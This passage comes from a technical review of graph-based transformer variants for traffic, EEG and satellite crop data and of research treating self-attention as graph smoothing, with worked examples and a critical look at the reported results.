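Qi, Do and colleagues first described the traffic-forecasting network in *Lightweight Transformer via Unrolling of Mixed Graph Algorithms for Traffic Forecast* (2025), and a revised paper followed in 2026. They treat forecasting as another missing-value problem. Each node in the graph is one road sensor's reading at one time, and the network uses the known past readings to fill in the future ones.

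The network uses two graphs. An undirected graph links readings taken at the same time by sensors that are connected by road. A directed graph links each sensor's reading to its own readings at several earlier times.

The usual penalty x'Lx works for the undirected graph but loses the direction of directed edges. Let W be the matrix of directed edge weights, with rows that sum to one, so that L = I − W. Transposing W reverses every edge, yet x'(I − W)x has the same value as before. Qi and colleagues therefore use a different penalty:

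‖x − Wx‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ)²

The penalty is zero when the value at every node equals the weighted average of its predecessors' values. For example, let nodes 1 and 2 both point to node 3 with weight 1/2. Nodes 1 and 2 have no predecessors, so each gets an edge to itself and adds nothing to the penalty. The signal (0, 2, 1) has zero penalty because 1 is the average of 0 and 2. If the edges are reversed, node 3 becomes the only predecessor of nodes 1 and 2, and the same signal has a penalty of (0 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

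Multiplying out the original penalty shows where the difference comes from:

(x₃ − ½x₁ − ½x₂)² = ½(x₁ − x₃)² + ½(x₂ − x₃)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

This is an ordinary undirected penalty with an extra edge of weight −1/4 between the two predecessors. The negative edge allows them to differ as long as their average matches the later value. Reversing the edges removes this term. Direction has no effect in a simple chain, where each reading depends only on the one just before it, because the penalty is the sum of squared differences between consecutive readings, which is the same forwards and backwards. Direction matters in the traffic network because each reading has several predecessors.

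The new penalty also restores the notion of frequency, which an asymmetric Laplacian lacks. The penalty equals x'(I − W)'(I − W)x, and the matrix (I − W)'(I − W) is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

An attention layer without a value matrix would replace x with Wx, so the penalty measures how much the layer would change the signal. Minimising the penalty is a different operation from applying the layer. The gradient of half the penalty is (I − W)'(x − Wx), and the transposed matrix carries corrections from later nodes back to earlier ones, whereas in a text-generating transformer a later token never changes an earlier one.

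### The solver and the graph modules

The full problem combines both graphs:

minimise ‖y − Hx‖² + a·x'Lx + b‖x − Wx‖² + c Σᵢ |xᵢ − (Wx)ᵢ|

Here y holds the past readings, H has the same role as in the image network, and L is now the Laplacian of the undirected graph. The last term is a directed version of total variation. This network can adjust the past readings slightly, whereas the image network keeps measured pixels exactly.

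Qi and colleagues solve the problem with ADMM, the method that the total-variation image network also uses. They make two extra copies of the signal, one for each graph. Every round has three parts:

- Conjugate gradient solves one linear system for the signal and one for each copy.
- The soft-thresholding function from ISTA acts on the entries of x − Wx.
- The multipliers change so as to pull the signal and its copies closer together.

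Qi and colleagues interpret these operations as a sequence of low-pass filters and present the whole block as the counterpart of a transformer's feed-forward layer. This comparison is looser than the one for attention, because a feed-forward layer processes each token separately, while every linear system here mixes information between nodes.

As in the image network, graph learning modules between the solver blocks compute the edge weights from feature distances d(i, j), with four modules in parallel in the role of attention heads. The features here come from nearby readings and information about position. The undirected weights get the symmetric normalisation of the Laplacian image network, so they are not a softmax. For the directed graph, the network divides each weight by the sum over all edges that lead into the same node:

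wⱼᵢ = exp(−d(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(−d(k, j))

This is a softmax over the predecessors of node j, and the weights enter the penalty unchanged. In this respect the traffic network is closer to attention than the image networks, whose solvers change the weights first.

In *Lightweight and Interpretable Transformer via Unrolling of Mixed Graph Algorithms*, Qi and colleagues give edges a direction only by allowing them to run from earlier readings to later ones. The distance d(i, j) is the same in both directions. In their conference slides, they still conclude that such a network can learn "directed attention scores", and the paper's lay summary calls directed relationships "analogous to directional attention scores". A transformer that ignores later tokens has the same built-in order, but its separate query and key matrices can add a learned asymmetry, which this network lacks.

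The directed penalty alone also cannot predict a rush hour that is still building up, because a weighted average of earlier readings cannot be higher than the highest of them. The trained parts of the network have to supply any rise above that reading.

### Forecasting errors

Qi and colleagues tested the network on PEMS03 and METR-LA, two standard road-sensor datasets from California with 358 and 207 sensors. They trained it on one third of the data and forecast traffic 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. The table gives the 60-minute errors for their network and some of the twelve others they compared it with. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, gives more weight to large errors than MAE, the mean absolute error.

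| Method | Type | Parameters | PEMS03 RMSE | PEMS03 MAE | METR-LA RMSE | METR-LA MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | linear regression on past values | not given | 30.54 | 18.31 | 12.59 | 6.99 |
| STID | feed-forward layers | 123,000 | 31.88 | 20.82 | 12.61 | 5.21 |
| AGCRN | network with a learned graph | 749,000 | 29.90 | 16.76 | 12.56 | 5.00 |
| PDFormer | transformer | 531,000 | 27.16 | 17.26 | 12.17 | 4.81 |
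| STAEformer | transformer | 1,404,000 | 38.36 | 23.68 | 12.58 | 4.79 |
| PatchSTG | transformer | 2,283,000 | 25.09 | 15.76 | 14.12 | 5.80 |
| SimpleTM | feed-forward layers | 540,000 | 25.56 | 15.97 | 11.96 | 5.49 |
| Unrolled mixed graph | ADMM on two graphs | 38,000 | 26.96 | 16.58 | 12.17 | 5.27 |

The graph network has lower errors than PDFormer on PEMS03 with 7.2% of the parameters. PatchSTG and SimpleTM have lower RMSE and MAE than the graph network on PEMS03 at all three horizons. On METR-LA, the graph network ties with PDFormer on RMSE but does worse on MAE, where it ranks seventh of thirteen.

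The network compares less well with other methods on longer forecasts. At 120 minutes, five other methods have a lower RMSE on PEMS03, and even linear regression has a lower RMSE on METR-LA (14.83 against 15.19), although its MAE there is clearly worse (8.90 against 7.14). According to the slides, the network is among the top three in four of the six combinations of data and horizon, but their own table shows this for three combinations by RMSE and only one by MAE.

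The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. When Qi and colleagues used all of it, PDFormer did better on every error measure on PEMS03. The image networks likewise had their largest advantage when trained on few patches.

The traffic results do show a reduction in model size. For 60-minute forecasts on PEMS03, a network with 38,000 parameters comes within about 8% of the best RMSE, and the model that achieves the best RMSE has 60 times as many parameters.

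### Are the central sensors congestion hubs?

Qi and colleagues also claim that the learned graph itself is informative. They measure each sensor's centrality using the Perron vector of the spatial weight matrix, which is the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. They plot the central sensors and identify them as congestion hubs.

This measure turns out to be very simple here. Let sᵢ be the sum of node i's raw weights, so that the normalised weight is wᵢⱼ/√(sᵢsⱼ). Multiply the normalised matrix by the vector with entries √sⱼ, and row i gives

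Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / √(sᵢsⱼ)) · √sⱼ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / √sᵢ = √sᵢ

The vector is unchanged, so it is an eigenvector, and on a connected graph it is the Perron vector. A sensor's centrality is the square root of its summed raw weights to its direct neighbours and does not depend on edges elsewhere in the road network.

A raw weight is at most 1, so a sensor's score increases with the number of its neighbours and with how closely its features resemble theirs. A sensor at a motorway interchange has many neighbours whatever the traffic, and congestion is also common there. If the features were identical everywhere, every weight would be 1 and the ranking would depend only on the number of neighbours. The central sensors could still coincide with congested places, even though the graph had learned nothing about congestion. Ranking sensors by their number of neighbours would be a useful control.

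The analysis is also observational, since Qi and colleagues did not intervene on the graph. To test whether forecasts depend on the hubs, they could have cut a hub's edges and, separately, the same number of edges at ordinary sensors, then compared how much the error rose. Without such a test, the plots may describe a pattern in the road network without explaining how the model reaches its forecasts.

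### Negative edges and balanced graphs

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Lightweight Transformer for EEG Classification via Balanced Signed Graph Algorithm Unrolling*, Yao, Eftekhar and colleagues (2026) built a network that uses EEG recordings to distinguish people with epilepsy from healthy people. Some pairs of EEG signals are anti-correlated, meaning one tends to rise when the other falls.

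A positive graph can only give such a pair a weight near zero, which allows the two values to differ but does not encourage it. With a negative weight, the term wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² falls as the difference grows, so minimising the penalty pushes the values apart.

Negative weights cause a mathematical problem, because the frequencies of a general signed graph are poorly understood. Yao and colleagues avoid it by using only balanced graphs, in which no cycle contains an odd number of negative edges. Equivalently, one can give each node a polarity βᵢ of +1 or −1 so that positive edges join nodes of the same polarity and negative edges join nodes of opposite polarity. Three sensors that are all anti-correlated with one another form an unbalanced graph, because their triangle has three negative edges.

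Their paper illustrates the idea with three nodes. Node 1 has polarity −1 and nodes 2 and 3 have polarity +1. The edges from node 1 to the others have weight −1, and the edge between nodes 2 and 3 has weight 2. The matrix for the signed graph, and the one for a graph with the same weights made positive, are

| Signed graph | | | Positive graph | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
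| 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |

Flipping the signs of the first row and then of the first column turns the left matrix into the right one. In general, if T is the diagonal matrix of polarities, the positive graph's matrix is T times the signed graph's matrix times T. This keeps the eigenvalues the same and only flips the signs of some eigenvector entries. The smoothest signal is constant, (1, 1, 1), on the positive graph and (−1, 1, 1) on the signed graph. A filter designed for positive graphs therefore also works on a balanced signed graph if we flip the signs of the readings at nodes with polarity −1 before filtering and flip them back afterwards.

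The diagonal entries in this example are sums of absolute weights, so a negative edge pulls two values towards being exact opposites. The network instead uses the ordinary Laplacian, which has signed sums on the diagonal, so a negative edge only pushes the values apart. Yao and colleagues chose it because anti-correlated signals need not be opposites if their averages are not zero, and they report that it worked better. For the three nodes, the ordinary Laplacian's lowest-frequency pattern is (−2, 1, 1), where node 1 is further from zero because both of its edges are negative. This Laplacian can have negative eigenvalues, so the network adds the same constant to every diagonal entry, which raises all the eigenvalues without changing the eigenvectors.

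Requiring balance changes these data very little. When Yao and colleagues built a signed graph directly from the correlations in the recordings, only 6 of 1,481 basic cycles had an odd number of negative edges.

### How the EEG network assigns weights and signs

The network splits a 12-second recording from each of 35 channels into six chunks, which gives a graph of 210 nodes. Positive edges connect consecutive chunks of the same channel. A small convolutional network computes features for every node. The distance d between the features of two connected nodes sets the size of their edge's weight, and the polarities set its sign.

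The paper gives two incompatible formulas for negative edges. The first sets the weight between nodes of opposite polarity to exp(−d) − 1, so a pair with very different features has a strong negative edge. The second, a normalised version, makes the weight proportional to −exp(−d), so the same pair has almost no edge. At a distance of 4, the weight before normalisation is −0.98 by the first formula and −0.02 by the second. The paper's comparison with attention weights uses the second formula, in which the strongest negative edges join nodes with similar features.

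It is similarly unclear how the polarities are updated. They start as the signs of the correlations with one chosen channel. According to the main text, later updates pick the polarity that makes the training signals smoothest. The algorithm in the appendix instead flips randomly chosen polarities and keeps the change if a score based on the validation loss does not get worse. Polarities chosen this way may simply help the classifier and need not reflect which channels are anti-correlated.

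Softmax cannot produce a negative weight by either formula. A transformer can still subtract one token's contribution from another's, because the value matrix can reverse a vector's sign. That matrix is the same for every pair of tokens in a head, so one simple way to add some neighbours and subtract others is to use two heads with opposite signs. A balanced graph needs only one sign per node added to a positive graph, and the averaging can then use positive weights.

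### From denoising to diagnosis

After building the graph, the network applies an approximately ideal low-pass filter. Each of its three blocks recomputes the graph and learns a single number, the filter's cutoff frequency, in place of a value matrix.

To diagnose epilepsy with the denoising filter, Yao and colleagues train one copy of the network to clean up recordings from healthy people and another to clean up recordings from people with epilepsy. They pass each new recording through both networks and predict the class whose network changes it less. They justify this by assuming that each network has learned to give the best estimate of a clean signal from its own class, so its error should be small for recordings of that class.

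The training departs from that assumption by adding a term that penalises each network for reconstructing difficult examples of the other class too well. Without this term, reported accuracy falls from 97.57% to 81.44%. Much of the classification ability therefore seems to come from training each network to reconstruct the other class poorly, which is not part of the denoising problem that the layers solve.

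Yao and colleagues evaluated the network on 10,356 recordings from 121 people. The default test divides the recordings into training, validation and test sets. With about 86 recordings per person, the same people almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, so a model could score higher by recognising individuals. A stricter test leaves out one person at a time.

| Method | Parameters | Default test, accuracy (%) | Person left out, accuracy (%) |
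|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours with time warping | not given | 87.78 | not given |
| Transformer | 1,849,771 | 85.12 | not given |
| Convolutional network on spectrograms | 11,533,928 | 99.20 | not given |
| EEGNet | 9,170 | 93.30 | 78.78 |
| FBCSPNet | 98,242 | 96.91 | 81.76 |
| Deep4Net | 321,227 | 96.58 | 78.62 |
| Balanced signed graph | 14,787 | 97.57 | 90.06 or 93.68 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that their network beats the transformer with less than 1% of its parameters. This is weak evidence about attention, because the transformer also does worse than a nearest-neighbour method. EEGNet is smaller than the graph network. The graph network's results are more impressive for people left out of training, where it loses at most 7.5 points while the three conventional networks lose between 14 and 18.

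Its exact score on that test is uncertain, since the main table lists 90.06% but the ablation table and appendix list 93.68%. Other figures are inconsistent too. Accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of patients and healthy people classified correctly, so it must lie between them. In the default test, these shares are 95.98% and 97.45%, but the reported accuracy is 97.57%. For the version without the extra training term, they are 97.67% and 99.32%, but the reported accuracy is 81.44%, so the size of that term's effect is doubtful. On a second collection, the TUH Abnormal EEG Corpus, the network reached 90.69%, just ahead of the best competing method at 90.22%.

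To test whether negative edges help, Yao and colleagues compared three kinds of graph on people left out of training. The positive graph scored 84.30%, an unbalanced signed graph 78.87% and the balanced one 93.68%. The unbalanced graph's low score is surprising if the data are nearly balanced, but that variant also uses a different formula for the weights and the other Laplacian, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. The gap between the positive and balanced graphs is better evidence that the signs matter.

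### Crop classification with an eigenvector

The networks for images, traffic and EEG all take a measured signal and return a smoother one. The crop network in *Deep Unrolling of Lanczos-based Laplacian Eigensolver for Crop Classification in Satellite Images*, from November 2026, instead uses satellite images only to build a graph, then labels each pixel, for example as corn or not corn, by the sign of its entry in an eigenvector.

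A convolutional network computes features from six spectral bands in three summer months. The edge weight between two nearby pixels is

wᵢⱼ = tanh((d* − dᵢⱼ)/ρ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their features and d* and ρ are trained numbers. The weight is positive for distances below d*, zero at d* and close to −1 for very different pixels. So the sign follows directly from the distance, without separate polarities. Training encourages positive edges within a class and negative edges between classes, but some edges end up with the wrong sign and the graph is only nearly balanced.

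On a perfectly balanced, connected graph, the signs of the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue give the nodes' polarities. In the pattern (−2, 1, 1) above, for example, node 1 has one polarity and nodes 2 and 3 have the other. If polarity stands for crop type, the signs are the labels. This eigenvector minimises x'Lx among all vectors of length one, so the link to smoothness remains. The Laplacian L here is a mixture of the two versions, one with signed sums on the diagonal and one with absolute sums.

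The network finds the eigenvector with an unrolled Lanczos algorithm. Each step multiplies the current vector by the Laplacian, subtracts the parts that point along the current and previous vectors, and rescales the result. After 15 or 20 steps, the algorithm combines the vectors into its estimate. In the unrolled version, trained factors scale the two subtractions, so the vectors are generally no longer perpendicular. The paper proves an error bound only for the original algorithm, and calls the theorem "a design guideline, not a guarantee" for the trained one. Training adjusts the steps to produce good labels, so the output may not be the eigenvector, much as a trained LISTA layer may not approach the best sparse code.

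Four tests each separated one kind of vegetation from everything else. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of pixels the method labels as that vegetation that are correct) with recall (the share of that vegetation's pixels that the method finds).

| Method | Parameters | Corn | Soybeans | Spring wheat | Grassland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, linear output | 945,450 | 0.910 | 0.845 | 0.745 | 0.706 |
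| Positive graph, normalised cut | 945,450 | 0.462 | 0.413 | 0.382 | 0.430 |
| Signed graph, standard eigensolver | 945,450 | 0.919 | 0.878 | 0.817 | 0.761 |
| Signed graph, unrolled Lanczos | up to 945,512 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.831 | 0.774 |
| SegFormer (transformer) | 3,738,949 | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.739 |
| MA-Net | 147,487,178 | 0.920 | 0.882 | 0.807 | 0.742 |

The unrolled network has the best F1 score on everything except corn, where MA-Net is slightly ahead. MA-Net also has higher accuracy on corn, soybeans and grassland. All but 62 of the unrolled network's parameters belong to its convolutional network. On corn, the same convolutional network with a linear output scores within 0.01 of the unrolled network. The gap is 0.07 to 0.09 on wheat and grassland, so the graph appears to contribute substantially there, although the two models also had different training objectives. Unrolling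 improves on a standard eigensolver by at most 0.015, and part of that may come from the extra round of training.

The normalised cut, a classical way to divide a positive graph in two, uses the same pretrained features and does little better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the features were trained for signed edges, but the lack of negative edges is also a plausible reason for the large gap. In a positive graph, a corn field surrounded by soybeans has only weak edges to them, and nothing connects it to the next corn field. In a signed graph, strong negative edges to the soybeans in between give both corn fields the same sign.

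A softmax weight near zero also makes one token irrelevant to another without marking the two as different. To mark that difference, the crop network departs further from attention than the other designs do. Its weights are neither positive nor made to sum to one, and its layers multiply a vector by a Laplacian without averaging any token values.

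## Ordinary self-attention as smoothing on a graph

The networks described so far replace attention with a graph module and a solver. Other researchers leave the transformer's layers unchanged and describe ordinary attention as smoothing on a graph. This description can be tested, because if every layer averages tokens with their neighbours, the tokens should become alike in deep layers.

### Tokens as the nodes of a complete graph

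*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) matches transformers to graph neural networks equation by equation. A graph neural network computes a message from each neighbour of a node, combines the messages with an order-independent operation such as a sum, and uses the result to update the node's vector. In attention, the message from token j to token i is the value vector vⱼ times the attention weight aᵢⱼ. The layer sums these messages, and the residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward layer update the token's vector. Graph attention networks do almost the same, but only along the edges of a given graph. Joshi concludes that a transformer is a graph neural network on a complete graph, where every token is a neighbour of every other. He attributes much of the transformer's practical success to hardware, because current chips multiply dense matrices far faster than they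 pass messages along sparse edges.

Self-attention has exactly the same form as message passing in a graph network, but this doesn't imply smoothing. A message can be any function of the two nodes, so a graph network can make neighbours' features less similar as easily as more similar. Whether self-attention smooths features depends on the value matrix.

### One layer as one smoothing step

Let A be the matrix of attention weights, and let x hold one coordinate of every token's vector. If the value matrix is the identity, attention outputs Ax, and

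Ax = x − (I − A)x

Here I − A is the random-walk Laplacian of the attention graph, and entry i of (I − A)x is the difference between token i and the weighted average of the tokens it attends to. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) connects this to heat flow. Heat on a graph follows dx/dt = −(I − A)x, which moves each node's temperature towards the average of its neighbours. Simulating this with a single time step of length 1 gives exactly Ax.

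For example, suppose there are two tokens with values 4 and 0. The first attends to itself with weight 0.8 and to the second with weight 0.2, while the second attends to the first with weight 0.4 and to itself with weight 0.6. Attention then returns 3.2 and 1.6. Each step with these weights multiplies the difference between the values by 0.4, so the first step reduces it from 4 to 1.6. With repeated steps, both values approach 8/3, the average of the starting values with the first token counted twice as much as the second.

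### When the step follows a gradient

Averaging is a gradient step on ½x'Lx only if the weights are symmetric, the graph is fixed, and the step is rescaled by node degree. The softmax does this rescaling when it divides by the row sum, but the other two conditions are harder to meet.

The weights are symmetric in the required sense if there are positive numbers dᵢ such that dᵢaᵢⱼ = dⱼaⱼᵢ for every pair of tokens. These products are then the edge weights, and dᵢ is the degree of node i. Two tokens with positive weights always meet the condition (in the example, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1). With three tokens, the product of the weights around the triangle must be the same in both directions:

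a₁₂a₂₃a₃₁ = a₁₃a₃₂a₂₁

Symmetric affinities, like those in Do and colleagues' graph module, guarantee this condition, but separate query and key matrices do not. In a model that generates text, the condition fails for any head that attends to earlier tokens, because the weight in the opposite direction is zero.

Researchers who want to compute x'Lx for a trained model therefore have to change the graph first. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) averages A with its transpose before forming the Laplacian. This gives a well-defined measure of smoothness, but the model still averages with the original A, so its steps need not lower that measure.

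The graph also changes with the tokens. Suppose two tokens are a distance r apart and joined by an edge of weight exp(−r²). Their penalty is r²exp(−r²), which rises until r = 1 and then falls. If the tokens are 2 apart, moving them slightly closer raises the penalty, because the edge weight grows by a larger factor than the squared distance shrinks. Averaging is therefore a gradient step on the penalty only if the weights are held fixed at their current values. A function that decreases at every layer would have to account for how the weights depend on the tokens, as some energy functions for transformers do.

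### Pure attention makes tokens alike

Repeated averaging does make tokens alike if nothing else happens between the layers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers, with no residual connections or feed-forward layers. They subtracted the best common vector from every token and measured the size of what was left, which can be called the spread r. For a layer with one head, they proved that

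new spread ≤ c r³

where c grows with the size of the query, key and value matrices. Fixed weights would shrink the spread by a roughly constant factor per layer, like the 0.4 in the example. The cubic rate comes from the way attention recomputes its weights. As tokens become alike, so do their queries, and soon every token takes nearly the same average.

With c = 1 and a starting spread of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then to about 0.002, then below one hundred-millionth. With a starting spread of 2, it rises to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't show whether the tokens collapse. The theorem therefore guarantees collapse only when the tokens are already fairly similar or the weight matrices are small, although Dong and colleagues observed it more widely in experiments.

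Dong and colleagues ran three trained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the tokens collapsed quickly in all three models. Removing the connections also gives the feed-forward layers inputs unlike those in training, and the researchers expect a retrained network to collapse more slowly.

Limiting which tokens can attend to each other does not prevent the collapse. According to the review *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), pure attention must collapse whenever all tokens can reach some common token, directly or through other tokens, within a fixed number of layers. In a text-generating model, the first token is this common token, since all later tokens can attend to it. Restricting attention to nearby tokens only slows the collapse.

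In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for image models. They call an operation a low-pass filter if repeating it makes the tokens' deviations from their mean vanish relative to the mean. Every softmax matrix has this property, regardless of how the layer computes its affinities. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the proof by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas may be deficient or lack some assumptions.

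Their theorem is about applying the same matrix repeatedly, whereas a transformer uses a new one in each layer. They extend it by showing that the product of several softmax matrices is also a low-pass filter. But this result is still about repetition, now of the whole product, and it does not limit how much variation remains after one pass through twelve layers.

A single layer can increase the variation between tokens. Suppose four tokens have the values 1, −1, 0 and 0. The first two attend almost only to themselves, the third to the first, and the fourth to the second. The output is close to 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the sum of squared deviations from the mean roughly doubles. Wang and colleagues' bound for one layer allows this, since it guarantees a decrease only if the value matrix is small enough.

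*SEBSFormer* (Zhang, Tu and Xu, 2026) later repeated the argument with the same limits. It presents a proof that attention removes fast variation from EEG signals, but the proof applies one fixed attention matrix many times and assumes that the matrix's eigenvectors roughly correspond to ordinary signal frequencies.

### Residual connections and value matrices

Wang and colleagues found that their bound no longer forces the deviations to zero once a layer has a residual connection, and that feed-forward layers can amplify the deviations. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) showed that fast variation need not fade as a transformer gets deeper, which Wang and colleagues had considered inevitable despite these findings.

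The analysis uses a simplified layer with a residual connection, the same attention matrix at every depth, and no normalisation or feed-forward layer. In the two-token example, a single number h stands for the combined effect of the value and output matrices, so the layer computes x + hAx. The common value in the table is the weighted average that the two tokens approached before.

| Update | Common value multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Difference relative to common value |
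|---|---|---|---|
| Ax (no residual connection) | 1 | 0.4 | × 0.4 |
| x + Ax (h = 1) | 2 | 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| x − ½Ax (h = −½) | 0.5 | 0.8 | × 1.6 |

When h is positive, the difference grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the common value, so the token vectors end up pointing in the same direction. When h is negative, the layer subtracts part of the average and makes the tokens more distinct. In general, the eigenvalues of the product of the value and output matrices take the place of h. Dovonon and colleagues proved that tokens converge to the same vector if these eigenvalues are all positive, and stay different if they all lie between −1 and 0. Even then, the token vectors usually become multiples of a single vector, so their rank still collapses.

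To test this, Dovonon and colleagues trained transformers with the eigenvalues restricted to one range or the other. A small image model trained on CIFAR-100 behaved as predicted. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the restriction had little effect, and the attention layers changed the balance of fast and slow variation slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction. They suspect that the normalisation layers caused this, because the learned weights in those layers can be negative and so reverse the effect.

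They also measured how each type of layer in trained models changes the ratio of the tokens' deviations to their mean, which smoothing should lower, and the average cosine similarity between tokens, which smoothing should raise. The table gives both changes.

| Model | Ratio, attention | Ratio, feed-forward | Similarity, attention | Similarity, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | −0.165 | +0.425 | +0.040 | −0.078 |
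| ViT-S (ImageNet) | −0.123 | +0.175 | +0.129 | +0.258 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet) | −0.535 | +0.061 | +0.163 | +0.005 |
| DeiT-B (ImageNet) | −0.961 | +0.258 | +0.192 | −0.052 |
| ViT-L (ImageNet) | +0.008 | +0.624 | +0.072 | −0.058 |
| DeiT3-L (ImageNet) | −1.012 | −0.604 | +0.211 | +0.117 |
| Crammed BERT (text) | +0.994 | +0.914 | +0.263 | +0.111 |

These figures are the best evidence that attention smooths tokens in ordinary trained transformers. Attention layers raise the similarity in all seven models and lower the ratio in five, while feed-forward layers raise the ratio in six. In the text model, the two measures give conflicting results on whether attention smooths. The evidence for graph smoothing in particular is weaker, because adding the same fixed vector to every token would also make the tokens more similar, without averaging over neighbours.

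Across the network as a whole, tokens become more alike with depth in ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L. They become less alike in the CIFAR-100 model, and in the text model they alternate between becoming more and less alike.

### A derivation with a Laplacian in place of attention

Ravuri and Lawrence (2025), in *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps*, derive a transformer block from a statistical model. Laplacian eigenmaps describes each point in a complicated dataset with a few coordinates. It links similar points in a graph, then looks for coordinates that keep linked points close together. In the probabilistic version, the graph Laplacian is a random quantity whose distribution depends on the coordinates, so finding good coordinates becomes statistical inference.

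If X holds one token vector per row, the function to minimise is, up to a constant,

tr(L(XX' + βI)) − log det(XX' + βI)

where β is a positive constant and L = I − A. The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, contains x'Lx for every coordinate x and draws linked tokens together. The log-determinant term keeps the tokens spread out over many directions. Ravuri and Lawrence compute A from the current tokens with a softmax over their dot products and hold it fixed while they differentiate. With step size η, a gradient step on the first term is then

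X ← X + 2η(A − I)X

An ordinary attention layer with a residual connection uses A where this update uses A − I. Subtracting the identity matters because it makes (A − I)x zero when all tokens are equal. In the two-token example, x + ½(A − I)x leaves the common value unchanged and multiplies the difference by 0.7, whereas x + ½Ax multiplies the common value by 1.5 and the difference by 1.2.

The derivation of the block's other parts is less convincing. Layer normalisation comes from requiring each token's vector to have a fixed length and entries that average to zero. The feed-forward layer comes from the log-determinant term, whose gradient Ravuri and Lawrence approximate by a multiple of X. The resulting step rescales every token by the same number, and the normalisation that follows cancels this rescaling, so the simplified feed-forward layer has no effect.

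The attention step also has a gap, because the gradient of the trace term is (L + L')X, which equals 2LX only if L is symmetric, and the softmax makes L asymmetric. The update is still a gradient step rescaled by degree, but on the penalty that uses the weights before the softmax divides them by their row sums. The derivation covers one head with simple initial weights, so it describes a transformer before training.

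Ravuri and Lawrence first built an eight-block transformer with hand-set weights and passed images of handwritten digits through it. The transformer had no training, yet the images formed clusters by digit. With more blocks, the clusters became extremely tight, as expected from repeated smoothing.

They then replaced A with A − I in two networks that they trained normally: nanoGPT, a small language model, on the works of Shakespeare, and a small vision transformer on ImageNet images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Validation results improved in both, but the paper plots the gains without stating their size, and the vision model reached only about 26% accuracy, compared with 40% for a published benchmark on the same images. In a third test, a GPT-2 model with about 125 million parameters reached a given training loss slightly sooner with the change, but this compares one run of each version.

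### Larger tests of the same change

Zhang and Papyan tested the idea more thoroughly. They used I − A instead of A − I, which makes no difference in training because the value and output matrices can reverse the sign. They replaced some or all of the attention heads in each layer with these "Laplacian heads", which add no parameters. They trained each version with three or four random seeds. Bits per byte measures the error in predicting text, so lower is better.

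| Task | Ordinary heads | All heads Laplacian | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | 75.12 | 77.04 | all 12 heads |
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 81.45 | 82.32 | 82.73 with 3 of 12 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised, accuracy (%) | 72.08 | 72.94 | 73.34 with 3 of 6 |
| ADE20K, segmentation score (%) | 30.27 | 30.04 | 32.11 with 3 of 6 |
| Text, 135 million parameters, bits per byte | 0.8775 | 0.8741 | all 6 heads |
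| Text, 477 million parameters, bits per byte | 0.7624 | 0.7570 | all 10 heads |
| Text, 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte | 0.6850 | 0.6790 | all 15 heads |

For CIFAR-100 and the supervised ImageNet test, the table uses the regularisation setting that worked best for the ordinary model, so the variant's advantage does not come from more favourable tuning. The relative gain on text increases with model size, from 0.4% to 0.9%. However, on three of the four image tests, a mixture of heads works better than Laplacian heads alone, which the derivation from Laplacian eigenmaps does not predict.

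### Attention as a graph filter with more terms

Signal processing usually builds graph filters as polynomials in a matrix that describes the graph. Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, regard ordinary attention as the simplest such filter, with A as its only term, and replace it with

w₀I + w₁A + w_K Aᴷ

Training sets the three coefficients. Ordinary attention has w₁ = 1 and the other two equal to zero, while Ravuri and Lawrence's version has w₀ = −1 and w₁ = 1. With suitable coefficients, the filter can also strengthen differences between tokens. Choi and colleagues present it as a remedy for too much smoothing.

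High powers of A take a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues substitute A + (K − 1)(A² − A) for Aᴷ. The approximation is crude. For K = 5, the exact power would multiply the difference in the two-token example by about 0.01, but the substitute multiplies it by −0.56. In practice, the network therefore uses a trained quadratic filter, whereas their theorem about which coefficients smooth the signal applies to the exact power.

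The filter raised the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer, from 79.8% to 81.1%. Two simpler remedies from Wang and colleagues, which amplify deviations from the mean by trained factors, reached 80.7% and 80.9%. The filter improved other models less. Swin-S, another vision transformer, went from 82.9% to 83.0%, and GPT-2's average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 18.806 to 18.764. RoBERTa's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 85.87 to 86.79, but Choi and colleagues chose the filter's settings separately for each task.

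The usefulness of such a filter may depend on the data. *ParaFormer* (2025), which proposes a related filter for graph data, argues that smoothing does transformers little harm on images and text because these already vary slowly from token to token. It predicts more harm on graphs whose neighbouring nodes tend to differ.

### Why a better block reveals little about the ordinary one

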